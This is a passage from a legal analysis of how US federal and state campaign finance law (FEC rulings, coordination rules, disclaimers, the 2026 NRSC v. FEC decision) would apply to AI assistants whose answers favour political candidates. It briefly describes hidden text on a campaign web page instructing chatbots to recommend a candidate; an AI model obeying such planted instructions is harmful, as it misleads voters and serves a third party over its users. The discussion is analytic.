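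Two of the complainants accused Twitter of a double standard because it had not blocked a New York Times story about Trump's leaked tax returns. The Heritage Foundation later made a similar criticism in *Election Panel's Giving Twitter a Pass on Hunter Biden Laptop Cover-up*. The commissioners answered that the Times had described the returns without republishing them, so its article had not broken Twitter's rules.

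It remained unclear whether anyone had hacked the laptop material. Twitter's chief executive, Jack Dorsey, said within days that blocking the links had been wrong, and the company changed its policy, according to *Reason*. The complaints still failed because the commissioners judged Twitter by what it had believed at the time, and a business decision still counted as one even if it was mistaken. The vote in August 2021 was unanimous, as two of the Republican commissioners, Dickerson and Trainor, noted in their *Supplemental Statement of Reasons*.

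In MUR 7834, Americans for Legal Immigration PAC accused Google, Facebook and Twitter of suppressing its views. It said Google had removed it from the first 100 pages of search results for "illegal immigration", and it cited leaked emails in which a Google employee criticised Marsha Blackburn, a Republican Senate candidate. The FEC's lawyers said the group had not connected the employee's opinions with anything Google did. They also thought it had given no reason to blame its ranking on politics rather than an ordinary algorithm. The lawyers accepted Google's and Facebook's general explanations, although neither company had explained which of its rules the group had broken. The commissioners approved the analysis 5–1 in February 2022, with Cooksey again dissenting, according to the FEC's *Certification* (2022).

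### What evidence might have changed the outcome

A company can't be sure of winning just by mentioning its brand. In the Google search case, the commissioners noted several kinds of evidence they had not seen, which are a fair guide to what a complaint about an AI assistant would need.

Evidence that a company departed from its normal procedures would be especially useful. If an executive skipped the company's usual tests in October, added a sentence about one Senate candidate to the assistant's system prompt, and removed it the day after the election, the company would struggle to describe the change as routine product improvement.

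Internal messages could also be evidence of an electoral aim, but only if they came from people with power over the product and concerned a specific decision. The executive's remark about the "Trump situation" was too vague, and nobody had tied the emails about Blackburn to any change in search results. Even a clear statement might not be enough by itself, given that Moore had openly hoped to influence an election.

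Contact with a campaign also matters because coordinated spending can count as a contribution. Staff links alone did not persuade the commissioners. In one of the Twitter cases, the complainant pointed out that a former Twitter policy director had joined Biden's transition team, which was separate from the campaign. A record of a campaign asking for particular answers from an AI assistant would be much stronger evidence of coordination.

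Most of this evidence would be inside the company. In the New York Post case, the FEC relied largely on Twitter's own account to decide a question about Twitter's motive. After Elon Musk bought Twitter and released some of its internal documents, the Heritage Foundation's *FEC Needs To Reopen Twitter Probe* argued that the FEC should look at the case again.

Even good evidence of motive might not convince every commissioner. In a 2024 case about a public letter on the same laptop, Commissioners Cooksey, Dickerson and Trainor argued in their *Statement of Reasons* that "anything of value" covers only goods and services with a market price.

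### Is the test in the statute?

MRC Free Speech America, a project of the conservative Media Research Center, calls the FEC's test a "fictitious, atextual" exemption in *The FEC's Blessing of Big Tech Censorship & Election Interference*. It complains that someone who buys advertisements for a candidate must report them, while Twitter or YouTube could remove the same advertisements, or run them for free, without legal consequences. It says nobody had challenged the test in court as of March 2025.

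Some of the group's claims are wrong. If YouTube ran one candidate's advertisements for free and charged everyone else, that would closely resemble CompuServe's free accounts, which the FEC refused to allow. The precedents for the FEC's test go back to 1976, so the group is also wrong that the FEC invented it under Biden, and Republican commissioners voted for these dismissals too.

The better reply is that FECA itself defines a contribution as something given "for the purpose of influencing" an election, though it doesn't mention a commercial exemption. Without the purpose requirement, a bookshop could make an illegal contribution by selling a candidate's memoir.

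But the critics have a point about mixed motives. A company can want to please its advertisers and also want Biden to win. The definition does not require that influencing the election be the only purpose, yet in these cases the FEC treated a credible business reason as if it ruled out an electoral one. That favours large platforms, because almost anything they do affects their brand. The FEC does recognise some limit, since it said in the Microsoft opinion that a company may not give campaigns free services merely to generate goodwill. A print shop that gave Smith free leaflets for the publicity would therefore probably lose. However, generating goodwill is hard to distinguish precisely from protecting a brand.

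### An assistant writes the words itself

Gmail's filter sorted emails and Google's search engine ranked pages that other people had written. Google stressed in its defence that even the fact checks in its search results came from outside publishers. An AI company can't say the same about its assistant's answers, because the assistant writes the text, even if it draws on outside sources.

The commercial-purpose test concerns why a company acted, not who wrote the words, so a company could still argue that its assistant discusses candidates because customers ask about them. However, an assistant can do more than a spam filter, which applies the same criteria to shops and Senate candidates and can only deliver a message or hide it. Claude, for example, told a voter, Mia Taylor, to choose Karen Bass. Anthropic could not fall back on the argument available to the makers of *Fahrenheit 9/11*,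 that their film never expressly told anyone how to vote.

The nearest precedent for a company's own words is a smaller part of the Twitter decision, which concerned labels Twitter added to some of Trump's tweets before and after the 2020 election, stating that claims of election fraud were disputed or that the Associated Press had called the race differently. One complainant compared the labels to free advertising for Biden. The commissioners accepted that Twitter had followed an existing policy, under which it labelled about 300,000 tweets, but they also applied a separate test for coordinated messages.

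Under that test, someone other than the campaign must pay for the message, the message must be of a kind the rules cover, and the payer must have had some dealing with the campaign. The commissioners thought Twitter might have met the payment requirement by spending company resources on the labels. But messages that a company publishes on its own website were not a kind the rules covered, and there was no sign that Twitter had discussed the labels with Biden's campaign. An AI company could likewise argue that answers in its own app are not a covered kind of message, and that it had no dealings with a campaign over them. An arrangement with a campaign would defeat only the second argument.

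## When could a candidate-favouring answer be an in-kind contribution or an independent expenditure?

An AI assistant's answer is most likely to be an illegal contribution if the company arranged it with a campaign. A US company that tilts its assistant towards a candidate on its own initiative is probably acting legally, though it may have to report the cost if the assistant tells people how to vote. An unintended skew is neither a contribution nor an independent expenditure.

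To show that a company made an illegal in-kind contribution, the FEC would have to show that the company provided something of value for the purpose of influencing a federal election, and that it gave this to a campaign or coordinated it with one. FECA's general limits on contributions apply only to elections for president, the Senate and the House, although its separate ban on foreign spending also covers state and local races. The general limits would therefore not apply to the advice Claude gave Mia Taylor about the Los Angeles mayoral race, whatever caused it.

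### Who would be giving it

An assistant cannot make a contribution itself. FECA applies to "persons", which means individuals, companies, unions and other groups of people, so the possible contributor is the company that runs the assistant.

That matters because an individual may give a candidate $3,500 per election, according to Covington's *Supreme Court Decision in National Republican Senatorial Committee v. Federal Election Commission* (2026), while a corporation may give nothing. A campaign also breaks the law if it knowingly accepts a corporate contribution, as the FEC's lawyers noted in the Google search case. A campaign that never learned of the company's help would not have knowingly accepted one.

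The case would be harder if an engineer secretly edited the assistant's instructions to help Smith. She would be using her employer's product for her own political ends, and the company could reasonably deny that it had given anything. That denial would be weaker if managers discovered the edit and left it in place until after the election.

### Is an answer a thing of value?

The federal regulation *Gift, subscription, loan, advance or deposit of money* (eCFR) lists staff, mailing lists and advertising services among its examples of in-kind contributions. If a company charges a campaign less than "the usual and normal charge", the difference is the contribution.

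An AI company would plainly make an in-kind contribution if it lent engineers to a campaign or gave it computing time that other customers have to buy. An answer that favours a candidate is harder to classify because it goes to a voter rather than the campaign, and companies don't normally sell such answers.

A similar question arose in MUR 7832, a 2021 FEC case about Twitter's blue tick. Twitter had declined to verify the complainant's account, and the complainant treated verification as a benefit that could amount to a contribution. The five commissioners who signed the main statement dismissed the case because Twitter had acted for commercial reasons. Commissioners Dickerson and Trainor wrote separately that a blue tick was not a "thing of value". They accepted that it could bring an account more followers and a higher profile, but Twitter did not sell ticks, users could not transfer them,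 and nobody could put an objective price on looking legitimate.

On this view, an ordinary answer that praises Smith has no value under FECA, since no company sells such answers. But this was the opinion of two commissioners, Dickerson and Trainor, not the FEC's ruling. They also conceded that people can buy followers and views on social media, which can "therefore [be] reliably valued". The same reasoning would apply to an assistant once its maker started selling mentions. If OpenAI charged shops for sponsored recommendations in ChatGPT and gave Smith's campaign the same service for free, even they would probably see a thing of value. Twitter's tick changed in this way when the company began selling it as part of a subscription in November 2022.

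The market-price argument seems too narrow to me as a general rule, but some limit is necessary.

An assistant's recommendation is not a contribution just because a campaign would pay a great deal for it. A famous actor's endorsement is also valuable because it is not for sale, and people don't generally consider giving one a contribution.

### Did the company mean to influence the election?

An unintended skew does not meet the purpose requirement. If ChatGPT's answers include more about an incumbent because newspapers have written more about her, nobody at OpenAI acted to elect her. The commercial-purpose test also favours the company, since it built the assistant to attract customers. Under that test, a benefit to the candidate is not enough to make an answer a contribution or expenditure.

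Deliberate tuning could meet the purpose requirement if, for example, an executive wrote that the company had to help Smith win. But purpose alone does not make the tuning a contribution. If the executive never dealt with Smith's campaign and gave it nothing, the company has at most made an independent expenditure.

A company that coordinates with a campaign has a much weaker argument that it acted for business reasons. Under the eCFR's *What is a “coordinated communication”?*, a payment for a coordinated message counts as made for the purpose of influencing a federal election. If the company's dealings with the campaign met every part of the coordination test, the FEC would not need separate evidence of that purpose, such as an internal email.

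### What counts as coordination

Under the FEC's test, a communication is coordinated if someone outside the campaign pays for it, its content is of a covered kind, and the payer has had certain dealings with the campaign. The rules on those dealings, called the conduct standards, are broad. Meeting any one of them satisfies the third requirement, even without a formal agreement.

The simplest standard is a request or suggestion. If Smith's campaign manager asks an AI company to have its assistant mention Smith's flood-relief bill whenever someone asks about flooding, and the company does so, the company has met this standard. It would also meet the standard if it suggested the change itself and the campaign agreed.

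A campaign can also become materially involved in decisions about a message, including its content, audience and timing. Smith's staff might review draft answers, or ask the company to show them only to users in Ohio. Another standard covers substantial discussions, in which a campaign passes on its plans or needs and the company uses that information. This standard would probably be met if the campaign told the company that it was losing older women over health care, and the company then adjusted what the assistant tells those voters.

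The last two main standards cover information that passes through a third party, either a common vendor or a former employee. A common vendor is a supplier that the payer hires to create, produce or distribute the message, and that has also done certain work for the campaign in the previous 120 days. The standard is met only if the supplier uses or passes on information from the campaign that matters to the message. The rule for former employees is similar. If a campaign strategist joins an AI company and uses the campaign's private polling to tune its assistant within 120 days, the company could meet the standard even if nobody on the campaign knew. If it did, the company would have made a contribution, but the campaign would not have accepted one.

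Having staff in common does not by itself meet any of these standards, so the technology employees on Biden's policy committee did not count against Google.

Most of the standards exclude information from public sources. A campaign may therefore rewrite its website so that chatbots pick up its message, and a company does not coordinate with the campaign merely because its assistant uses the page. But hidden text on the page instructing chatbots to recommend Smith looks like a request from the campaign, and the exclusion for public sources does not apply to requests. Even so, it would be odd to hold a company responsible for a request that only its software had processed, especially if its engineers were trying to block such tricks.

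The rules also let a company fill gaps in its assistant's information about a candidate. A campaign's answers to questions about the candidate's policy positions do not meet any of the conduct standards for coordination, provided the campaign does not discuss its plans or needs. OpenAI could have asked Rachel Fetty Anderson's campaign for her position on immigration, which ChatGPT could not describe to Adam Johnson in West Virginia.

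### An arrangement between a company and a campaign

A campaign that pays the normal price for sponsored answers is buying advertising, not receiving a contribution, and must report the purchase like its other spending. If the company gives the campaign a discount that other customers would not get, the discount is an in-kind contribution, which FECA bans because the giver is a corporation.

The question is harder when a company changes its assistant's answers for free at a campaign's request. This meets the conduct standard, but the company can still argue, as in the Twitter case, that messages on its own website or app do not meet the content standard.

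Two arguments could get round this defence. If the company normally sells placement in its answers, free placement looks like the free advertising services that the regulations list as an example of a contribution. Under a broader rule in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Coordination* (2024), coordinated spending can also be an in-kind contribution even if it isn't for a coordinated communication. That rule would fit engineers' time spent on a campaign's project fairly well. It is less certain whether it can cover the answers themselves, because a broad reading would make the content standard largely redundant. Twitter's labels on Donald Trump's tweets did not settle the matter, since there was no sign of coordination.

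A free, secret arrangement should probably count as an illegal contribution, but the company would have a serious argument that it doesn't. That argument would help little if the candidate had promised something in return, such as a vote against an AI safety bill. Such an exchange would be close to what the Supreme Court called the hallmark of corruption, "dollars for political favors", in *National Republican Senatorial Committee v. Federal Election Commission* (2026), and federal bribery law could also apply.

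### What the Supreme Court changed in June 2026

In that case, usually called *NRSC v. FEC*, the court removed the limits on what political parties may spend in coordination with their own candidates. It heard the case in December 2025 and decided it 6–3 on 30 June 2026. Depending on the state, the 2026 limits had ranged from $65,300 to $130,600 for a House candidate and from $130,600 to about $4.1 million for a Senate candidate.

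Justice Brett Kavanaugh, writing for the majority, held that the only legitimate reason to restrict campaign finance was to prevent the exchange of money for official acts, or the appearance of one. The government had argued in earlier cases that the party limits stopped donors from evading the caps on gifts to candidates. Kavanaugh thought that the caps, disclosure, and rules against earmarking a party donation for one candidate already did enough to prevent that. Justice Elena Kagan replied in dissent that a donor who may give a candidate $7,000 could now give a party up to $500,000 to cover the candidate's bills.

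A party can therefore build a chatbot to promote Smith, let Smith's staff write its instructions, and spend as much as it likes. Before the ruling, a chatbot for a House race could have used up the party's whole allowance.

The decision does not give AI companies the same freedom. In a footnote, the Supreme Court said it was not addressing limits on outside groups' coordinated spending, because parties have an especially strong interest in working with their candidates. Akin Gump's *Supreme Court Strikes Down Federal Limits on Coordination between Political Parties* (2026) concludes that the restrictions on individuals, PACs and super PACs remain in place. An AI company also cannot avoid the ban on corporate contributions by giving a party free engineering work.

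More challenges are likely, and Covington expects them to focus on the limits on direct party contributions to candidates and individual contributions to parties, and on the ban on federal contractors contributing to super PACs. Even if these challenges succeeded, a corporation still could not give a candidate free services, although the court's stricter approach could help a company that challenged the ban on doing so.

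### A chatbot run by a campaign or advocacy group

In the simplest case, a campaign runs its own chatbot, pays for it and reports the cost as it would for leaflets. The company that supplies the underlying model makes no contribution if it charges the normal price. It does not have to serve every party, and the FEC's lawyers note that a supplier may choose its political customers by objective business criteria.

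Dean.Bot, the chatbot that imitated Dean Phillips, belonged to a super PAC. If a bot like this urges people to vote for a candidate and the super PAC has not coordinated with the campaign, the cost is an independent expenditure. If the candidate's staff help write the bot's answers, the super PAC risks making an illegal contribution, though it is again uncertain whether answers on the super PAC's own website meet the content standard.

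AI companies could create an unusual common-vendor problem by supplying both a campaign and an outside group that supports its candidate. Suppose Smith's campaign uses Claude to draft advertisements and identify persuadable voters, and a super PAC pays Anthropic for the model behind its pro-Smith chatbot. Anthropic might then be a common vendor. This would matter only if Anthropic used or passed on Smith's private plans in producing the chatbot's answers, which could happen if the campaign's conversations became training data. A written policy that keeps the two customers' information apart can protect the companies involved, but only if it works and they distribute it to the relevant staff and clients.

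### If the answer is "vote for Smith"

After *Citizens United*, the FEC's *Independent Expenditures and Electioneering Communications by Corporations and Labor Organizations* removed the agency's bans on corporate independent expenditures and on corporate express advocacy to the general public. An AI company could legally buy a television advertisement reading "Vote for Smith" or tell its assistant to give users the same advice.

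If an assistant's answers counted as independent expenditures, the company behind it would have to report their cost. According to the FEC, a company that is not registered as a political committee must file a quarterly report once its independent expenditures for an election pass $250 in a calendar year. Until the 20th day before the election, it must also report within 48 hours of spending $10,000 or more, and again for each further $10,000. After that, it must report within 24 hours of spending $1,000 or more, and again for each further $1,000. The 24-hour reporting requirement ends 24 hours before election day.

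A company that prints "vote for Smith" on a leaflet is more obviously advocating something than a company whose assistant produces those words at a user's request. If a volunteer asks the assistant to write a leaflet for Smith, the message is clearly hers, and the assistant is closer to a word processor. If an undecided voter asks whom to choose and the assistant names Smith, neither the voter nor any employee has supplied that conclusion.

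The best argument for treating the answer as the company's own is that the company built the assistant, profits from it, and could stop it from recommending candidates. But an independent expenditure, like a contribution, requires an electoral purpose. A company that only wanted to answer its customers' questions has not spent money for that purpose, even if some answers use the words "vote for". This probably protects the company when the skew is unintended.

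The company should lose the protection if an employee adds "recommend Smith" to the system prompt, because the company has then chosen the conclusion, even if the assistant words it differently each time. Similarly, a firm that told canvassers to promote Smith would still be responsible if it let them choose their own words.

Suppose the employee instead writes "stress Smith's achievements, but never tell anyone how to vote". The answers might help Smith just as much, but most would not be express advocacy, so the company would have no independent expenditure to report. The FEC's definition also covers some messages without the usual phrases, if a reasonable person could read them only as urging a vote. A balanced-looking answer with three good points about Smith and one about her opponent is unlikely to qualify. The reporting rules therefore give a company that wants to elect Smith a reason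 to avoid explicitly urging people to vote for her.

### Comparing candidates side by side

Many users ask for a comparison of candidates rather than a recommendation. The closest federal rule covers voter guides and appears in the eCFR among the rules on corporate communications. A corporation's spending on a guide for the general public is neither a contribution nor an expenditure if the guide meets either of two sets of conditions.

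The easier set has only two conditions and does not require the guide to be balanced. The company must not work with the candidates on the guide or produce it at their request, and the guide must not expressly urge a vote for or against anyone.

The stricter set of rules is meant for voter guides based on candidates' replies to questions. The company must give all the candidates for a seat an equal opportunity to respond, with some exceptions for presidential races. It may not give one candidate greater prominence or substantially more space than the others. It also may not include an "electioneering message" or score the replies in a way that conveys one.

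If an assistant's comparison counts as a voter guide, the company can rely on the easier conditions. ChatGPT gave Johnson several of Senator Capito's positions and very few of Anderson's, which would have been a problem under the stricter conditions but not the easier ones. The easier conditions would probably also allow an assistant to say "You agree with Smith on seven issues out of ten", but they would not allow it to add "so you should vote for her".

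The 1996 version of the voter guide rules gave companies two options, one of which barred any contact with candidates about the guide, as a federal appeals court described in *Clifton v. Federal Election Commission* (1997). Under today's wording, an AI company is fairly safe asking every campaign to check its candidate's listed positions if the company keeps control of the text. Letting one campaign rewrite its opponent's entry would be a clear mistake.

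The same rules let a corporation endorse a candidate publicly. The cost of announcing the endorsement doesn't count as a contribution or expenditure if the company doesn't coordinate the announcement with the campaign and spends very little on it, for example by sending a press release to its usual media contacts. An assistant that repeated the endorsement to millions of users would go well beyond that kind of announcement.

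### Foreign-owned assistants

FECA bars foreign nationals from making contributions or independent expenditures in federal, state and local elections, including the Los Angeles mayoral race. Foreign nationals include companies organised or based abroad, but not permanent US residents. If Mistral in France or DeepSeek in China deliberately tuned its assistant to tell Americans to vote for Smith, it would break the law, while a US company that did the same would only have to report it.

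The ban on foreign spending in elections would not cover an unintended skew, because a company without an electoral purpose has made no contribution or expenditure. It might not cover subtle steering either. In *Bluman v. FEC* (2011), a federal court upheld the ban but read its limits on independent spending as covering express advocacy, not speech about political issues. A foreign company that made its assistant more favourable to Smith's policies could argue that those limits did not apply.

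The ban on election spending by foreign nationals can affect American companies too. FEC rules forbid foreign nationals from taking part in a company's decisions about its election spending, and AI companies employ many engineers who are neither citizens nor permanent residents. If one of them helped decide that an assistant should recommend a candidate, an otherwise legal independent expenditure could become a violation.

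Models that anyone can download create another difficulty. Suppose a Chinese developer trains a model to favour Smith, and an American company unknowingly uses it in a customer-service assistant. Only the developer had an electoral purpose, but it is outside the United States, and investigators would have trouble proving what it intended.

### What would 10 million answers be worth?

Suppose an assistant has 10 million conversations about a presidential election, all tilted towards one candidate, and each uses one cent of computing. The computing costs $100,000 in total, but other reasonable ways of valuing the conversations give very different figures. The advertising prices and the engineer's pay below are illustrative assumptions.

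| What is being valued | Assumption | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Extra work needed to create the tilt | One hour of an engineer's time at $150 | $150 |
| Computing for the conversations | 1 cent each | $100,000 |
| Equivalent display advertising | One advertisement per conversation, at $20 per 1,000 | $200,000 |
| Equivalent clicks on search advertisements | One click per conversation, at $2 each | $20 million |

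Computing is the easiest cost to calculate, but the company would have paid most of it anyway, because users would have asked about the election whether or not the answers favoured anyone. Favouring a candidate may add only the cost of writing one sentence in the system prompt. But $150 seems far too low a value for something that reaches people in 10 million conversations.

Advertising prices come closer to what the help is worth to a campaign, but it isn't clear which kind of advertisement is comparable. Someone who asks for advice and reads the reply is more attentive than someone who scrolls past a banner. However, many of the conversations might be about polling hours, or involve people who had already decided how to vote.

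FEC regulations do not settle how to value candidate-favouring answers. They value a free service at its normal market price, which suggests looking at advertising prices. But the company could reply that it charges users nothing for an answer, and that the FEC accepted a normal price of zero for Gmail's spam filtering. For a coordinated message, the campaign must report the "usual and normal value", which the regulations explain as the amount of the payment. The value and the payment are the same when a supporter buys a television advertisement, but for an AI assistant's answers they could differ by millions of dollars.

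A coordinated gift from a corporation would be illegal even at $150, but the figure would determine what the campaign had to report. For a company acting alone, it could determine whether the spending was publicly disclosed at all. If all 10 million answers told users to vote for the candidate and the company counted the cost of computing, it would pass the $250 threshold after 25,000 conversations and the $10,000 threshold after a million. If it counted only the engineer's hour, it would never have to file a report.

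## Can a chatbot's answer be an electioneering communication?

A chatbot's answer can't be an electioneering communication under current federal law, because the category covers only television and radio. If the category included chatbots, it would reach further than the rules on contributions and independent expenditures, because it requires neither an electoral purpose nor express advocacy.

Congress created the electioneering communication category in 2002 to deal with advertisements that avoided express advocacy. According to the Brennan Center's *State Electioneering Communication Definitions*, these ads commonly urged viewers to call an elected official about an issue.

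### The definition, part by part

A message is an electioneering communication only if it meets all the applicable conditions in the Code of Federal Regulations section *Electioneering communication*. The table applies these conditions to a comparison of two Senate candidates that ChatGPT wrote for Adam Johnson in West Virginia.

| Part | What the rule requires | Johnson's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | A television or radio station, cable system or satellite system distributes it | Fails: text sent over the internet |
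| Candidate | It refers to a clearly identified federal candidate | Passes: it named Senator Capito |
| Timing | It appears within 60 days before a general election, or 30 days before a primary or nominating convention | Passes if he asked on or after 4 September 2026 |
| Audience | At least 50,000 people in the state or district can receive it | Fails: it went to one person |

The candidate condition is easy to meet, since a nickname, a photograph or the words "the incumbent" is enough. The audience condition is harder to apply to a chatbot. Under the regulations, a television or radio audience is measured by the number of people within reach of a station's signal or an estimate of how many live in subscribing households. The regulations include no method for counting people who might have received a similar answer if they had asked. Presidential races have different audience rules, with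 no 50,000-person requirement for the general election.

Anyone who spends more than $10,000 in a calendar year to produce and air electioneering communications must report the spending to the FEC within 24 hours. The messages must also state who paid for them. Corporations may pay for them, but foreign nationals may not.

Simply adding chatbots to the list of media would be a blunt reform, because it would cover answers with no skew as well as those with an unintended one. Apart from the news exemption, the definition doesn't distinguish a fair comparison from an attack, so a company could have to report the cost of accurately telling voters where Capito stands on immigration.

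### Assistants on television

Suppose a super PAC buys a television advertisement in October in which an AI voice answers questions about Smith's record. If 50,000 people in her state can receive the ad, it is an electioneering communication, whether a person or a language model wrote the words. If the ad also includes the words "vote for Smith", the super PAC would normally report it as an independent expenditure instead, because the definition excludes spending that the law already requires to be reported that way.

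A station could also show an assistant's comparison of the candidates on its evening news. The broadcast would meet the four conditions, but the definition exempts news stories, commentary and editorials on stations that no party, political committee or candidate owns or controls.

Voice assistants in television sets are a closer case. A smart television normally gets its answers over the internet, which the rule excludes. But if a cable company answers through its own voice remote, the reply may travel through "the facilities" of a cable system, as the rule requires. The company could still argue that the reply is an internet message, and that an answer sent to one living room can't be received by 50,000 people. The second argument would fail if the company played the same spoken summary to every subscriber.

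### Why unpaid answers are not public communications

The FEC's coordination test mostly relies on a wider category, the *public communication*. Congress defined this category to include broadcast, cable and satellite messages, newspapers, magazines, outdoor advertising, mass mailings, telephone banks and "any other form of general public political advertising", but did not mention the internet.

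In 2002 the FEC excluded the internet completely. In 2004 a federal court rejected this in *Shays v. FEC* because it would have let campaigns coordinate online advertising with outside groups without limit. The FEC responded with *Internet Communications* (2006), which covered paid advertisements on other people's websites but left out unpaid material (the internet exemption). The paid category now covers messages "placed or promoted for a fee" on another person's website, digital device, application or advertising platform.

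An ordinary ChatGPT answer is therefore outside the category because nobody paid to place it and the app belongs to OpenAI, which produced the answer. The law firm Wiley's alert *FEC Adopts New Rules for Internet Communications and Candidate Salaries* describes a similar limit, under which the rule excludes messages whose only costs are for creating them or for placing them in a forum the speaker controls. Wiley was thinking mainly of organisations that pay staff to post online, but an AI company's own app also fits the description.

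The FEC wanted to avoid making ordinary people account for the cost of blogging about candidates. That is a good reason to exempt someone who writes a post in an internet café, but a much weaker reason to exempt a company that talks to millions of voters. The rule treats them alike because it depends on payment, not audience size.

If a campaign has an AI voice telephone voters, the calls may count as a telephone bank, which the FEC defines as more than 500 identical or substantially similar calls within 30 days. The AI might say something different on each call, but if all the calls followed the same instructions to promote a candidate, the FEC would have a good argument that they were substantially similar.

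The exemption is less certain for distribution deals. Suppose an AI company pays a phone maker to install its assistant on every handset. The assistant's answers would then appear on another person's application or device after the payment of a fee. But the company would be paying to distribute the whole assistant, not to place a message about Smith. The exemption probably still applies unless the payment is related to the political content.

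### How far the exemption stretches: Correct the Record

Even if an answer is exempt, the work of producing it may not be. The main case on this began with Correct the Record, a super PAC that openly worked with Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign in 2015 and 2016. It avoided paid advertising and said the usual limits on coordination therefore didn't apply.

In October 2016 the Campaign Legal Center complained to the FEC that Correct the Record had spent close to $6 million in coordination with Hillary Clinton's campaign. The money had paid for a 30-person "war room" during Clinton's testimony to Congress about the Benghazi attack, a poll during a Democratic debate, and people hired to confront her critics online. Neither Correct the Record nor the campaign reported any of this as a contribution. Correct the Record argued that these were costs of producing material it posted on the internet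 for free.

The FEC's lawyers recommended finding reason to believe that both sides had broken the law. In June 2019 the four commissioners then in office split 2–2 and dismissed the complaint. The two who opposed an investigation wanted to exempt every cost of producing an unpaid internet message, including travel, consultants and overheads. Under that exemption, a super PAC could have commissioned a poll for a candidate and posted the results on a blog without reporting any of the cost as a contribution.

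In December 2022 a federal judge ruled against the FEC, calling its reading of the exemption a loophole "through which a truck could drive" (*Campaign Legal Center v. Federal Election Commission*, D.D.C. 2022). On appeal, the judges asked the FEC's lawyer for a limiting principle, and the lawyer answered that "we are not big on limits". The appeals court agreed with the lower court in July 2024. Judge Pillard held that the exemption couldn't cover spending "only tangentially related" to an eventual post (*Campaign Legal Center v. Federal Election Commission*, D.C. Cir. 2024).

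The ruling was narrow. The Campaign Legal Center had not challenged the exemption for unpaid posts themselves, and it accepted that some related costs, such as video production, were also exempt. Pillard left the FEC to decide where the exemption ended.

The FEC still has not done so. In October 2024 its commissioners voted 4–2 against finding reason to believe a violation had occurred, then dismissed the complaint again. Commissioners Broussard, Dickerson, Lindenbaum and Trainor explained that the statute of limitations had expired. The FEC had also mistakenly allowed both committees to close down during the lawsuit, which would make their records hard to obtain. The commissioners voted 5–1 to have staff draft a proposed rule on these costs, but no new rule had taken effect by June 2026.

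The Federal Election Commission (2024) summarised separate statements by two other commissioners in a court filing. Sean Cooksey thought the debate poll was too remote from the blog post to be exempt, but he thought staffing, technology and design costs generally were exempt even if a candidate was involved. Ellen Weintraub thought the FEC should not have dismissed the case either time. She said it had been "too credulous" at first and then "decided too much time had passed".

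On 28 January 2025 the district court ruled that the second dismissal complied with its order, according to the FEC's *District Court issues Memorandum Opinion and Order in Campaign Legal Center* (2025). The Campaign Legal Center appealed on 11 February, the last event in the agency's case history, *Appeals court affirms summary judgment in CLC v. FEC* (2024).

The unsettled question for AI companies is therefore whether an engineer's pay counts as a contribution. Suppose Smith's campaign asks a company to favour her, and an engineer spends an hour rewriting the assistant's instructions. On Cooksey's view, the engineer's pay for that hour is probably an exempt cost of producing unpaid internet messages. But the district court pointed out that the FEC's 2006 explanation treated a committee's payment to a blogger as a potential contribution, even if the blog post was exempt. By that reasoning,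 the engineer's pay could count as well. If the company also ran a private poll for Smith to find out which arguments work, the poll's cost would probably be a contribution on either view.

Pillard's opinion could also help to value the answers if they lost their exemption. She wrote that a coordinated gift counts at its normal value even if it cost the media owner nothing, which would favour valuing the answers at advertising prices.

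### When somebody pays

If Smith's campaign buys an advertisement beneath ChatGPT's answers, the ad is a public communication because the campaign is paying to use somebody else's app. Sponsored text within an answer should count too, because it is similar to a paid search result. The FEC's *Internet Communication Disclaimers and Definition of "Public Communication"* (2022) notes that the agency already treated "directed search results" as a form of advertising in 2006.

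The 2022 rule, in force since March 2023, requires a campaign's advertisement to carry a clear notice of who paid for it. If someone else pays, the notice must also include whether a candidate authorised the message. According to State and Federal Communications (2022), the advertiser may use a shortened notice if the full one would take up more than 25% of the advertisement.

Chatbots have plenty of room for a sponsorship notice, but they might omit it. An assistant could leave out the words "paid for by Smith for Senate" when it paraphrases the sponsored passage or when a user asks for a one-sentence summary. The safest design would be for the company to display the notice outside the generated text, where the model cannot remove it.

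A chatbot run by a campaign or advocacy group may need a disclaimer even without paid placement. Political committees must put disclaimers on their public websites, so a super PAC with a bot like Dean.Bot on its site would have to identify itself there. If it also bought ads promoting the bot, those ads would be public communications.

The disclaimer rule still leaves a large gap. It applies to public communications from political committees, and to those from anyone else that contain express advocacy or ask for contributions. Suppose an oil company independently pays for an assistant to mention in October that Smith voted for three tax cuts. The message needs no federal disclaimer because the company is not a political committee and the message does not expressly urge a vote. The company also does not have to report it as an electioneering communication, because it appears online. If the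 company spent more than $10,000 on the same message on television, it would have to report the spending and identify itself.

For now, some AI companies' own policies are stricter than the law. When OpenAI announced its advertising test in January 2026, it said it would label advertisements, separate them from ChatGPT's answers, and keep them away from sensitive subjects such as politics. Anthropic said the following month that Claude would carry no advertisements and that advertisers would not influence its answers. Elon Musk, by contrast, told advertisers in August 2025 that they would be able to pay to appear in Grok's suggestions. Companies can change these policies at any time, including during a campaign.

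### Bills and state laws

The Honest Ads Act, which Senators Amy Klobuchar, Mark Warner and John McCain introduced in 2017, would close the gap in the oil company's case. It would extend the definition of an electioneering communication to messages that someone pays to place or promote on an online platform, and would drop the audience condition for them. Large platforms would also have to keep public records of political advertisements. The House passed these provisions in 2019 and 2021 as part of a broader election bill, the For the People Act, but the Senate did not.

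The bill would cover a sponsored mention of Smith in ChatGPT but not an unpaid answer, even if OpenAI had tuned the assistant to favour her.

Many states go further than federal law in their own elections. The Brennan Center counted 25 states with definitions of electioneering communications, most of which extended beyond broadcasting, although that count is now old. Maryland's definition includes digital messages, but it too requires that someone pay to place or promote them, so an ordinary chatbot answer about a candidate for governor would fall outside it.

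Washington State's wording is broader. It lists "digital communication" among the covered media and does not expressly require a fee for placement, so the argument for covering an unpaid answer about a state or local candidate in the 60 days before an election is stronger. The message must still reach a minimum cost or market value, which again raises the problem of pricing an answer. The law also defines the sponsor as the person who pays for the communication. That definition fits an advertiser much better than a company whose assistant is answering a voter's question, and a court might well hesitate to apply it to such a company.

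## Do the press exemption and the First Amendment protect AI answers about candidates?

AI companies can't yet rely on the press exemption, because the FEC has never decided whether an AI assistant counts as press. The First Amendment is probably a better defence. It would likely defeat a law forbidding assistants to favour candidates, but not a well-drafted rule requiring campaigns and companies to disclose who paid for an answer.

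### How the press exemption works

A newspaper can endorse Smith, print a million copies and report none of the cost to the FEC. FECA excludes the cost of news stories, commentary and editorials from its definition of an expenditure, and FEC regulations also exclude it from contributions. The statute's exemption covers broadcasting stations, newspapers, magazines and other periodical publications. The regulations add websites and "any Internet or electronic publication".

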